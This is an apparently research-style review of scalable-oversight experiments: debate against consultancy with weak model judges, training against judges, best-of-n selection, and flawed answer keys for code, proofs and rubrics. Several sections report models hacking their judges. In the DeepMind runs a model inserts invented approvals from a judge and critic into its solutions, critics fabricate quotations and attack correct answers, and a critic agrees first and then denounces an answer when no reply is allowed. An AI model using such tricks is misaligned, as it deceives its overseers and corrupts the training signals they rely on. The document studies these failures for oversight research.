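| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | 14.0 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
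| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B | 15.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

All five gains remain statistically significant on every measure, so the commenter's worry doesn't overturn the result. But it is partly justified for Qwen on mathematics, where the gain is as large as on code when measured by macro-F1 but less than half that size when measured by balanced accuracy.

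A gain of 14.3 points in balanced accuracy is a gain of 0.286 in Youden's J. If a model really improved by ten points during training, its reward would therefore rise about three points more with debate than with consultancy. For Qwen on mathematics, the difference would be only about one point.

### A critic who is free to agree

The team accepted the same commenter's other objection, that a critic who may agree with the proposer isn't an adversary. In its prompts, the team had described the exercise as collaborative and warned the critic that it would lose if it objected to an answer the judge found correct. For future training, the team proposes to reward and penalise the two models when they disagree and to give neither a reward when they agree, except that both lose if both are wrong. It also wants to test a zero-sum game.

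Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, prefer collaboration to debate because debate rewards models for persuading the judge, and persuasion may not serve the truth. That is a fair reason to design a method this way, but it doesn't answer the commenter's question about whether the judge could cope with a model that was trying to mislead it.

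The May results leave that open because the critics' objections were usually sound. On code, the larger Qwen critic objected to 22.7 per cent of the answers, and about 85 per cent of the answers it objected to were wrong, so a judge could do well by believing it. If an opponent had to attack every answer, only 26 per cent of the answers it attacked would be wrong, and a judge that believed it would reject them all.

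False objections to code can also be convincing. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that reduced a counter, so it got the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the faulty trace. False objections made up 3 to 11 per cent of the critics' verdicts on code, but less than 2 per cent of those on the puzzles, where the worked examples make a false rule easier to expose.

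Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested assigned opponents outside code and logic in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and gave about half of the judges a false belief about the topic beforehand. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy brought no improvement. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

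Model judges gave mixed results. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose with debate from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that may be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both models already knew most of the answers, so debate had more chances to mislead them than to correct them. Repeating the CodeContests+ experiment with a critic that must always object would be a harder test of the larger Qwen judge, because about three-quarters of the objections would be to correct programs.

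## What checkable tasks have shown about training against a weak judge

The experiments on verdicts kept the answers fixed and varied what the judge read. In training, the answers also change, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. Elasky and colleagues' May paper does not cover the value of debate in training.

Reward hacking can look like progress. In an invented example, a judge approves 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. The model then learns to give a kind of wrong answer that the judge approves 80 per cent of the time. Its accuracy falls to 60 per cent, but its average reward rises to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.86. The decline would show only if the answers were checked against an answer key not used in training.

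Judges that do well on ordinary answers can still fail like this. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems against judges that nearly always graded its normal answers correctly. They first taught the model to occasionally give a few kinds of worthless answer, some of which the judges accepted. In control runs without this preparation, the model exploited nothing in 300 training steps. In the main runs, it exploited its judge in 12 of 36. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of worthless answer with the highest product of two rates: how often the model gave it before training against the judge, and how often the judge accepted it.

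The exploitation happened only on hard problems. Training again used GRPO, here with groups of eight answers. GRPO scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If the judge approves six of the eight, each approved answer scores about 0.5. If it approves only one, that answer scores about 2.5, so the model learns far more from it. On a problem the model can rarely solve, the one approved answer may well be a wrong one that fooled the judge. This is a concern for scalable oversight, which is meant for hard problems.

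*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models are easily trained to exploit judges that work from a prompt alone when grading school mathematics, and that the answers that fooled the judges were ordinary-looking wrong solutions.

### Training models to argue

The first experiments on debate training taught models to argue better for assigned answers. One attempt in 2023 did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had more success with the hidden-passage questions from QuALITY. They trained a small Llama 3 model as a debater and rewarded it according to a GPT-4 Turbo judge's confidence in its side. After the debater was trained, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 questions. Training the model as a consultant, with no opponent, produced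 no such gain.

After training, the debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story, which probably explains much of the improvement. Rebuttals seem to have mattered little, since judges were right 77 per cent of the time after debates and 75 per cent after reading two consultants who never saw each other's speeches. Because the experimenters assigned the answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate trains a model to give right answers more often, which is what a developer would want from it.

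### Accuracy under a judge alone

In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using a private dataset similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

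When the judge read only the model's solution, accuracy on held-out problems rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key. The model had learned to use authoritative language, rely on shortcuts, and insert comments written as if the judge or a critic had already approved the solution. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30 per cent complete, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

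In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, to which the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? The model reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 arrives next and is typed first. The judge repeated this argument and approved it.

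But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order, or be absent. The correct count is therefore

Σ C(7, k) · (k + 2) = 448 + 256 = 704, with k running from 0 to 7.

The model's solution included invented approvals from both the critic and the judge, although this run had no critic.

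### Accuracy with a critic

In the debate runs, the same model also played the critic and learned from both roles. The critic could reason privately at any length, but the researchers limited its visible critique to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. Accuracy took longer to peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, but it peaked slightly higher and then stayed near that level. The judge's verdicts also kept agreeing with the answer key for much longer.

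In one debate, the model had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and answered about 15.86. The critic objected that this value came from a case no three positive numbers can produce. The judge worked through the objection and rejected the answer. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, which is close enough that a judge who only checked whether the answer looked reasonable would probably have approved it.

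Developers would use the critic only during training. Kenton and colleagues keep the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the proposer's answers improve. In the previous section's debates, by contrast, a false objection that changed the verdict was a failure.

The improvement in peak accuracy is small, and its exact size is uncertain:

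| Reward from | Runs | Peak accuracy, per cent | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3 | 75.9 |

The performance gap recovered, about 45 per cent, is uncertain. It would be 23 per cent if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 66 per cent if the answer key's true peak were at the lower end of its interval. The intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

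Kenton and colleagues think the plateau matters more than the higher peak, and this seems right. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its accuracy is more useful than one that briefly reaches a similar level and then declines.

### Keeping the critic under control

The plateau depended on limiting the critic's visible output. In preliminary runs without this limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver must prepare for any objection. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

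The limits did not make the critic honest. In some runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training it rarely confirmed any. It pointed out genuine gaps in the reasoning, but it also objected to the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These objections rarely won a majority of the standard judge's votes. They might succeed more often against research plans, which nearly always contain some ambiguity.

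A word limit might also do more harm on such a task. A critic can identify a bad step in a proof in 100 words, but could need many more to explain why two distant passages in a medical trial plan bias its result.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that the judge, more than the critic, held debate back. The researchers froze the proposer and trained critics using the answer key. A critic rewarded for labelling solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too unlikely to change its verdict.

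Another team, working at about the same time, found that accuracy can improve even while the critic fools the judge. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics. With a weak Llama judge, debate produced better solutions than training with the judge alone, but worse ones than training on the answer key. Yet the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to attack everything harshly. When the critic spoke twice, it first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

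A model can still learn to solve problems when the judge rejects most correct solutions. If the judge approves 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, a correct solution earns four times as much reward on average. The evidence is thin, however, because the published curves come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens.

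### Weaker judges and other remedies

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The model then learned to fool it faster. Adding a critique helped, and following the critique with a rebuttal helped more. With both, accuracy with the weakened judge was nearly the same as with the standard judge and a critique alone. Rebuttals did not help with the standard judge, which fits the finding that they seldom changed verdicts on code and puzzles.

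In these runs, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer answered in bold type and capitals. The method improved the solutions but did not produce the careful exchange of arguments that people usually expect from a debate.

Two simpler remedies failed. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, and the model learned to exploit this faster than it exploited single verdicts. The judge's preferences evidently depended on things other than correctness. Training on a judge's rankings of research plans could have the same problem, even if rankings avoid the trouble with pass marks. The second remedy required the model to present its solution in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and didn't prevent the decline.

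Training on more questions helps somewhat, since hacking developed faster with only a fifth of the data. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the same trick can fool a judge on many different questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behaviour on many others.

The team also told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. Training overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was close to that of the ordinary runs. The researchers acknowledge that this was a mild test, because an instruction is probably easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

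### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment imitated them without changing the model. For each question, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the resulting debates. The team could then calculate what would happen if the proposer always submitted the best-scoring of n solutions, or the critic used the most damaging of m critiques.

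This method is called best-of-n. If a pool contains N answers and the judge ranks them from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of selecting the answer with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that all n draws have rank r or lower. The second is the chance that they all rank below r, which has to come off because the answer itself was then never drawn. Here is an invented pool of five answers, in which the judge's favourite is wrong:

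| Rank | Judge's score | Correct? | Chance, n = 1 | Chance, n = 2 | Chance, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | No | 20% | 36% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.80 | Yes | 20% | 28% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 0.60 | Yes | 20% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.30 | No | 20% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.10 | No | 20% | 4% | under 0.1% |

As n goes from 1 to 2 to 10, the average score of the selected answer rises from 0.55 to 0.73 to 0.93. The chance that it is correct rises from 40 to 48 per cent, then falls to 11 per cent. This is a small example of over-optimisation. A little selection helps because the judge is right about the worst answers, but more selection favours the one kind of wrong answer that the judge overrates. If a critic exposed that mistake and cut the answer's score to 0.2, picking the highest-scoring of ten answers would give a correct one 99 per cent of the time.

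The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, on 28 questions from three datasets. On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. On the first ARC-AGI puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so selecting for a weak judge's score doesn't always reduce accuracy.

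Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, and it counteracted the over-optimisation on LiveCodeBench and the formal proofs, which were written in Lean. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and the puzzles, but on the proofs it lowered accuracy while making the proposer win more often. Giving the proposer more tokens to think with worked better than debate on the proofs, but not on the other two datasets. Perhaps rebuttals failed on the proofs because neither debater could run the proof checker, so the judge had to choose between two confident accounts of what a proof step would do.

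### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from selecting the most damaging critiques, since ordinary critiques did about as well. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on an opponent who tries as hard as possible to win.

The effect behind this average varied between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, harsher selection helped because the better critiques contained a numerical counterexample. One program was supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree, but it used a formula guessed from the sample case. The critics tried a tree with two points attached to a centre, for which the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and so found no error, while in a strong critique the critic calculated 4, which completely convinced the judge.

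The correct average is 5. The first step reaches one of the points, and the walk then needs four more steps on average to reach the other. The critic had chosen an input that exposed the error in the formula, but its own calculation was wrong too. The experiment uses the answer key to grade solutions, not critiques, so this case counts as a complete success.

In a follow-up, one of the researchers separated two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. Much of the benefit might therefore come from having several independent reviews rather than stronger opposition.

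Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary training runs, fixed critics did no better than the judge alone, so they consider it essential to train the critic along with the proposer. Both findings could be right, because best-of-n can only choose among answers the model already gives, whereas training can lead it to new ones, including some that exploit a fixed critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its selection may have been too weak to show when a stronger critic is needed.

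The study is too small to settle the question, because with only ten programming questions, noise could hide a modest benefit from better critics. Each question with rebuttals took about 52,500 calls to the debaters and cost about $500, so all 28 would cost roughly $14,000. To save money, the team switched off the debaters' private reasoning, and as a result critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one. The judge answered with a single word, though a judge that reasoned first gave similar results on LiveCodeBench. Best-of-n also can't show whether a trick learned on one question spreads to others, which seems to be a large part of how training goes wrong.

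### What the reward could not show

A developer who saw only the rewards would have drawn the wrong conclusions from several of these experiments. In the DeepMind study, the judge-alone runs looked more successful than debate because their reward kept rising, while debate kept the reward down. In the experiment with the Qwen3 model, the judge began rejecting correct solutions, so the proposer seemed to be failing while its accuracy improved. On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal looked like an improvement because the proposer won more debates. In each case, the developer would have needed an answer key to find out how the quality of the answers had changed.

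Reading the transcripts would have caught some of the problems, even without an answer key. A solution that contains its own favourable verdict is suspicious, and so is a critic that writes in capitals. But an ordinary wrong solution has no such signs, and people would miss it on tasks that are too hard for them to check.

Having true answers for a small share of prompts might be enough to prevent the worst failures of training against a weak judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on its own evaluations of its reasoning until its accuracy collapsed, while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for just 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse. On many fuzzy tasks, experts could probably grade 1 per cent of the answers, though their grades would be less certain than the answer to a maths problem. Kenton and colleagues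 suggest using a more powerful judge that takes no part in the training as a cheaper way to measure progress on such tasks.

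## Whether a correct final answer shows that the work is correct

Final-answer grading can mislead even in mathematics, where answers seem certain. A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and the answer key can be wrong.

### Two debates about mathematics

In an appendix to their May paper, Elasky and colleagues describe two of the pilot debates, both between Qwen models, that led them to leave mathematics out. One was about sharing candies among 25 students. The proposer assumed that in the worst case all 25 scores would differ, so the students would get 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 24 candies, or 300 in all. The critic called the derivation logically sound and endorsed the total, which does not match the official answer.

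The question appears to be a known competition problem. A teacher must hand out all N candies after a test. Students with equal scores get equal amounts, and a student with a lower score gets fewer, possibly none. What is the smallest N that works whatever the scores turn out to be? Suppose 24 students tie and one does worse. With 300 candies, giving the 24 students 12 each leaves 12 for the last student, who should get fewer, and giving them 13 each would take 312. So 300 fails, and the smallest number that works is 600:

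- If all 25 students tie, N must be a multiple of 25, say 25m.
- If one student does worse than the rest, the other 24 must get more than the average, so at least m + 1 each. That requires 24(m + 1) ≤ 25m, so m is at least 24 and N is at least 600.
- With 600 candies, the teacher can start everyone on 24 and then, for every two students with different scores, move one candy from the lower scorer to the higher. Nobody loses more than 24.

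The proposer had in effect answered an easier question, in which the teacher may keep leftover candies. The critic checked the arithmetic but didn't question that reading of the problem. Final-answer grading catches this failure by the critic, because 300 doesn't match the answer key and the critic's approval would count as a mistake.

The other debate is a better argument against final-answer grading. The proposer had to find the largest value of a ratio over all concave sequences (those whose differences never increase). It asserted that the sequence fᵢ = n − i, which falls by the same amount at each step, gives the largest value, and it computed the ratio for that sequence. The critic accepted the assertion and went on to check the arithmetic. The final number was right, so the critic's approval counts as correct under the answer key, although the critic never properly checked that no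 other sequence does better. If a more careful critic had pointed out this gap and the judge had then rejected the solution, the test would have scored the rejection as an error.

Elasky and colleagues brought mathematics back in June with corrected labels. The corrections would not have changed the result of the concave-sequence debate, because its label was already right. The June scores therefore show how well judges recognise correct final answers, but they are weaker evidence of whether judges recognise valid solutions.

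In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions have the right answer, but 14 of those 70 rest on invalid reasoning. A judge that spots every invalid argument approves the other 56. Graded against a final-answer key, its true positive rate is 56/70 and its false positive rate is 0, so its Youden's J is 0.8. A judge that can't follow the reasoning but has memorized the answers from its training data scores 1, the maximum.

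### How often right answers come with faulty proofs

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, tested how often solutions with correct final answers also had valid proofs. They collected such solutions to problems from a set of 112 and asked people with experience of olympiad-level competition to mark the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar numbers of correct final answers, but when solutions also needed a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8 per cent and o3's by almost 30 per cent.

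The human marks contain errors too. Two people marked about a tenth of the full collection of 5,062 proofs, and they agreed 90.4 per cent of the time. If each marker errs independently with probability p, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 5 per cent.

That is close enough to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8 per cent loss to make the figure uncertain, but it can't explain o3's loss. Most disagreements arose because a marker overlooked an error, so the true losses may be larger.

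In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on 400 short-answer problems and on 60 problems that require a proof. Experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7, and the table gives the share of available points each model earned.

| Per cent | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
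| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 55.2 | 17.6 |
| o4-mini | 67.9 | 37.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |

Each column uses different problems, so the drop from left to right doesn't measure how many right answers had bad proofs. The order of the models is more informative. o3 and DeepSeek R1 are level on short answers, but o3 earns nearly twice as many points on the basic proofs. Grok 4 beats GPT-5 on answers but scores lower on proofs. o3 also scores about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro here, so its poor result in the Open Proof Corpus may depend on the problems or the instructions.

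The gap persists in newer models. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collects research-level problems from mathematicians, who also grade the proofs, and has since added models from 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 75 per cent on questions with a final answer and gave complete proofs for 49 per cent of the tasks. On the 45 problems that have both parts, the correlation between the final-answer and proof scores was 0.51. Part of the gap may come from the design, because the final-answer questions are follow-ups to the main task. For example, one task is to find a formula that counts certain graphs, and its follow-ups are to find the count in three particular cases, which a model might compute without being able to prove the formula.

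The flaws in these proofs are hard to spot. According to Schmitt and colleagues, a model often makes a single mistake, such as an unjustified simplifying assumption, and presents it confidently as a well-known result. Different models sometimes take the same wrong shortcut, so agreement between them could be misleadingly reassuring.

A flawed step doesn't always make a solution worthless. *GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark that checks each step a model takes when it reasons about a supplied text. The model still reached the correct answer in 49.5 per cent of the attempts with at least one unfaithful step. Sometimes it used memorized facts instead of the text, and those facts happened to be right. In other cases it made a mistake and corrected it in a later step.

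Training on final answers rewards a solution that reaches the right answer by luck as much as a proper derivation. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines a small Qwen model trained this way and sorts its correct answers with flawed reasoning into six types. In a "miracle step", the model jumps to a crucial result that no earlier step supports.

### Marking the whole proof

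An alternative to checking only the final answer is to mark the whole solution. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset for testing how well models can do this. It has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 solutions, one per problem from each of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Five experts marked the solutions from 0 to 7. When more than one expert marked the same solution, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time.

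A model used reference solutions to write a marking scheme for each problem, and the experts judged about 85 per cent of the schemes reasonable. One problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. Its scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of the three main steps. A solution with a flawed proof of the key lemma can score at most 5 points, and one that only checks specific examples scores 0. The experts used the schemes as guides and gave credit for valid proofs that used a different approach.

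The automatic graders did much better when they had this information:

| What o3 received besides the problem and the proof | Average error, points | Within one point of the experts, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 49.5 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5 |
| Both, median of five runs | 0.93 | 77.7 |

The last column makes the graders look more accurate than they are. The median mark was 1, according to the conference poster by Ma and colleagues, so a grader that gave every proof a 1 would be within one point at least half the time. Without a marking scheme or a reference solution, o3 did no better than such a grader would.

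Unaided, o3 also overrated the worst proofs the most, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. Even the best version sometimes gave high marks to solutions that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods but whose central claims were false. It also treated some fatal logical errors as minor gaps. A model in training could learn to exploit these mistakes.

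ProofBench provides some evidence that detailed marks are more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 new problems, then used different graders to pick the best proof for each problem. Experts would have picked proofs worth 4.62 points on average. The proofs picked by the best automatic grader averaged 4.14, while those picked by a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. The comparison is narrow, because o3 wrote every proof and did all the automatic grading.

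Grading proofs could also be a good task for testing debate, because weak judges make enough mistakes for a critic to correct. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested several models on human-graded proofs, including some that Elasky and colleagues used as judges. Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy of 76.6 per cent, which is a Youden's J of 0.53. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, reached 87.7 per cent.

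The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated a wrong step and approved it, or supplied a missing argument without noticing that the proof lacked it. The critic in the concave-sequence debate may have done something similar. More specific instructions helped. Naik and colleagues combined 12 verdicts, most of them from prompts that looked for particular kinds of error, and accepted a proof only if at least eight approved it. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent. A debate experiment should therefore include this kind of prompting as a baseline. Otherwise, researchers may credit the critic with an improvement that better instructions would also have produced.

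Researchers could run such an experiment without paying for new marking. Critics could examine proofs from ProofBench or the 1,000 graded solutions that Luong and colleagues released, and a weak judge could give its verdict with and without the critique. Researchers could then check the verdicts against the experts' marks. Training a model this way would be harder, because it would keep writing new proofs that nobody had marked.

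### When the key itself is wrong

Matching the answer key doesn't show that the work is correct if the key contains mistakes. BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, has an average of 5.6 tests per task. Elasky and colleagues audited it with language models that read the instructions, the tests, a reference solution and a debate about the task. The audit flagged 646 tasks, or 57 per cent, many of them for more than one fault.

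| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Instructions allow two or more reasonable readings | 552 |
| Test crashes or demands something impossible | 358 |
| Test accepts trivial or dummy programs | 243 |
| Instructions contradict themselves or misdescribe the input or output | 72 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 6 |

The auditors classed 927 of these 1,231 faults as serious enough to affect whether a program passes. The counts are estimates, because models made most of the judgements. A stronger model reviewed only five cases to check their reliability, and agreed on all of them. The audit did find nine of ten faults that users had already reported publicly.

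Task 120 shows how a careful program can fail. The task is to produce a series covering a range of dates, with a length that matches the number of days in the range, counting both the start and end dates. The range from 1 to 10 January therefore has ten days, but the test subtracts the first date from the last and requires a length of nine. In the debate on this task, both models wrote programs that returned ten values. The judge approved both programs, but they failed the test.

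If a critic truthfully tells the judge that such a program follows the instructions, the answer key counts the critic as wrong, and a judge who believes the critic is scored as having made a false positive. A critic who wrongly objected to the tenth value would count as right, so training on this key would teach critics to make that false objection.

The repair for task 120 changed the instructions to match the test. This was probably the only repair allowed, because the procedure rejected any new test that the reference solution failed, and the reference solution presumably returned nine values. The rule stops a repair from breaking a good solution, but it can't reveal a mistake that the reference solution and the test share.

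Other fields have the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit that found faults in all six physics benchmarks it examined, such as wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. In many cases, a model had solved the problem correctly and the reference solution was wrong.

### Whether faulty tests explain the February result

Elasky and colleagues blame such faults for the worst result of the February experiments, in which the judge approved 90 per cent of wrong answers after a debate and 30 per cent without arguments. But Elasky and Nakasako had repaired BigCodeBench before those experiments. They found broken tests in 171 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208, and their repairs raised the accuracy of judges' verdicts by 20 to 25 percentage points. The later audit covered the original, unrepaired tasks, so its total of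 646 doesn't show how many faults remained in February.

It is possible to work out how many there would have to be. Let s be the share of the supposedly wrong answers that were really right. Suppose the judge approved all of those after a debate, and approved truly wrong answers at the same 30 per cent rate as before. To produce the 90 per cent figure, s must satisfy

s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.9, so s ≈ 0.86.

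If faulty tests explained the whole rise, about six in seven of the "wrong" answers would have to be right. Without the arguments, the judge approved only 30 per cent of the "wrong" answers, so it would have rejected about two-thirds of the right ones among them. That seems unlikely, since it was more accurate overall without the arguments than after debates. Faulty tests could account for part of the rise, because a strong model's few failures on an easy dataset will include many mistakes in the answer key.

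The May paper's explanation also conflicts with the February result, in which the judge approved more programs. According to the paper, faulty tests hurt debate more than consultancy because a critic can win by pointing out that a good program will fail a bad test. That would lead the judge to reject more programs. For faulty tests to raise approvals, the debaters would have had to persuade the judge that valid programs were valid. The team could check this by running the February programs against the newer tests.

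### Better tasks, repaired keys and proof checkers

For the May experiments, Elasky and colleagues chose tasks whose answer keys match what the tasks ask for. In competitive programming, the program is both the answer and the work, so it can't be right for the wrong reasons the way a number can. A faulty program can still pass if the tests miss the inputs on which it fails, so the extra tests in CodeContests+ are useful. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver has to get every cell of a grid right, which is hard to do by guessing. However, most tasks, including writing research plans, don't have answer keys that match this well.

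Repairing an answer key keeps more tasks in use, but it takes expert time, and some faults can't be repaired well. Elasky and colleagues excluded four BigCodeBench tasks because their instructions could be read in two ways that led to opposite verdicts. In mathematics, even a repaired key can't be used to tell whether a correct answer came from a proof or a lucky guess.

A proof checker can show that the work is correct. Lean is the most widely used one for this purpose. Someone states a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and results already proved. It would not have accepted the concave-sequence solution without a proof that no other sequence does better.

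In 2025, formal proofs were still much harder for models than proofs in natural language. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the best specialised model they considered solved less than 19 per cent of a set of university competition problems in Lean, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in English, solved almost 83 per cent of a sample from the same set. They report that Seed-Prover, a private agent system, had solved 50 per cent of the set in Lean.

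Lean checks the proof of the theorem as stated, but not whether the statement matches the original question. If someone formalised the candy problem but left out the condition that the teacher must hand out every candy, Lean would accept a correct proof that the answer is 300. People or models still have to compare the formal statement with the English one, though this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

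*ProofGap* (2026) applies Lean to single steps of written solutions, so a model has to prove only one step at a time. This could help grade critics. If a critic objects to a step and a model then proves that step in Lean, the objection was probably mistaken. A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence, since the step might be true but too hard for the model to prove. To confirm the objection, someone would have to prove that the step is false.

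## Whether a rubric score is a sound answer key

Most fuzzy tasks have no automatic checker like Lean, so an oversight test on them would need a grader to use a rubric to judge which answers are good. The resulting answer key can be wrong if the rubric's criteria are wrong or if the grader misjudges whether an answer meets them.

### Who writes the rubric

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, more quickly and cheaply than an expert. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much less accurately models judge answers when they use model-written rubrics instead of human-written ones. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and everyday matters, with a record of which answer people preferred. They kept pairs that are easy to misjudge, for example because the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long as the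 better one or sounded more confident. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Model judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with one they had written, or with the annotators' rubric.

| Judge's accuracy, per cent | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
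| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Without a rubric, the first two judges scored below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, probably because so many of the worse answers looked better.

The models' rubrics tended to miss requirements unstated in the request. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The annotators' rubric required the answer to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3 per cent.

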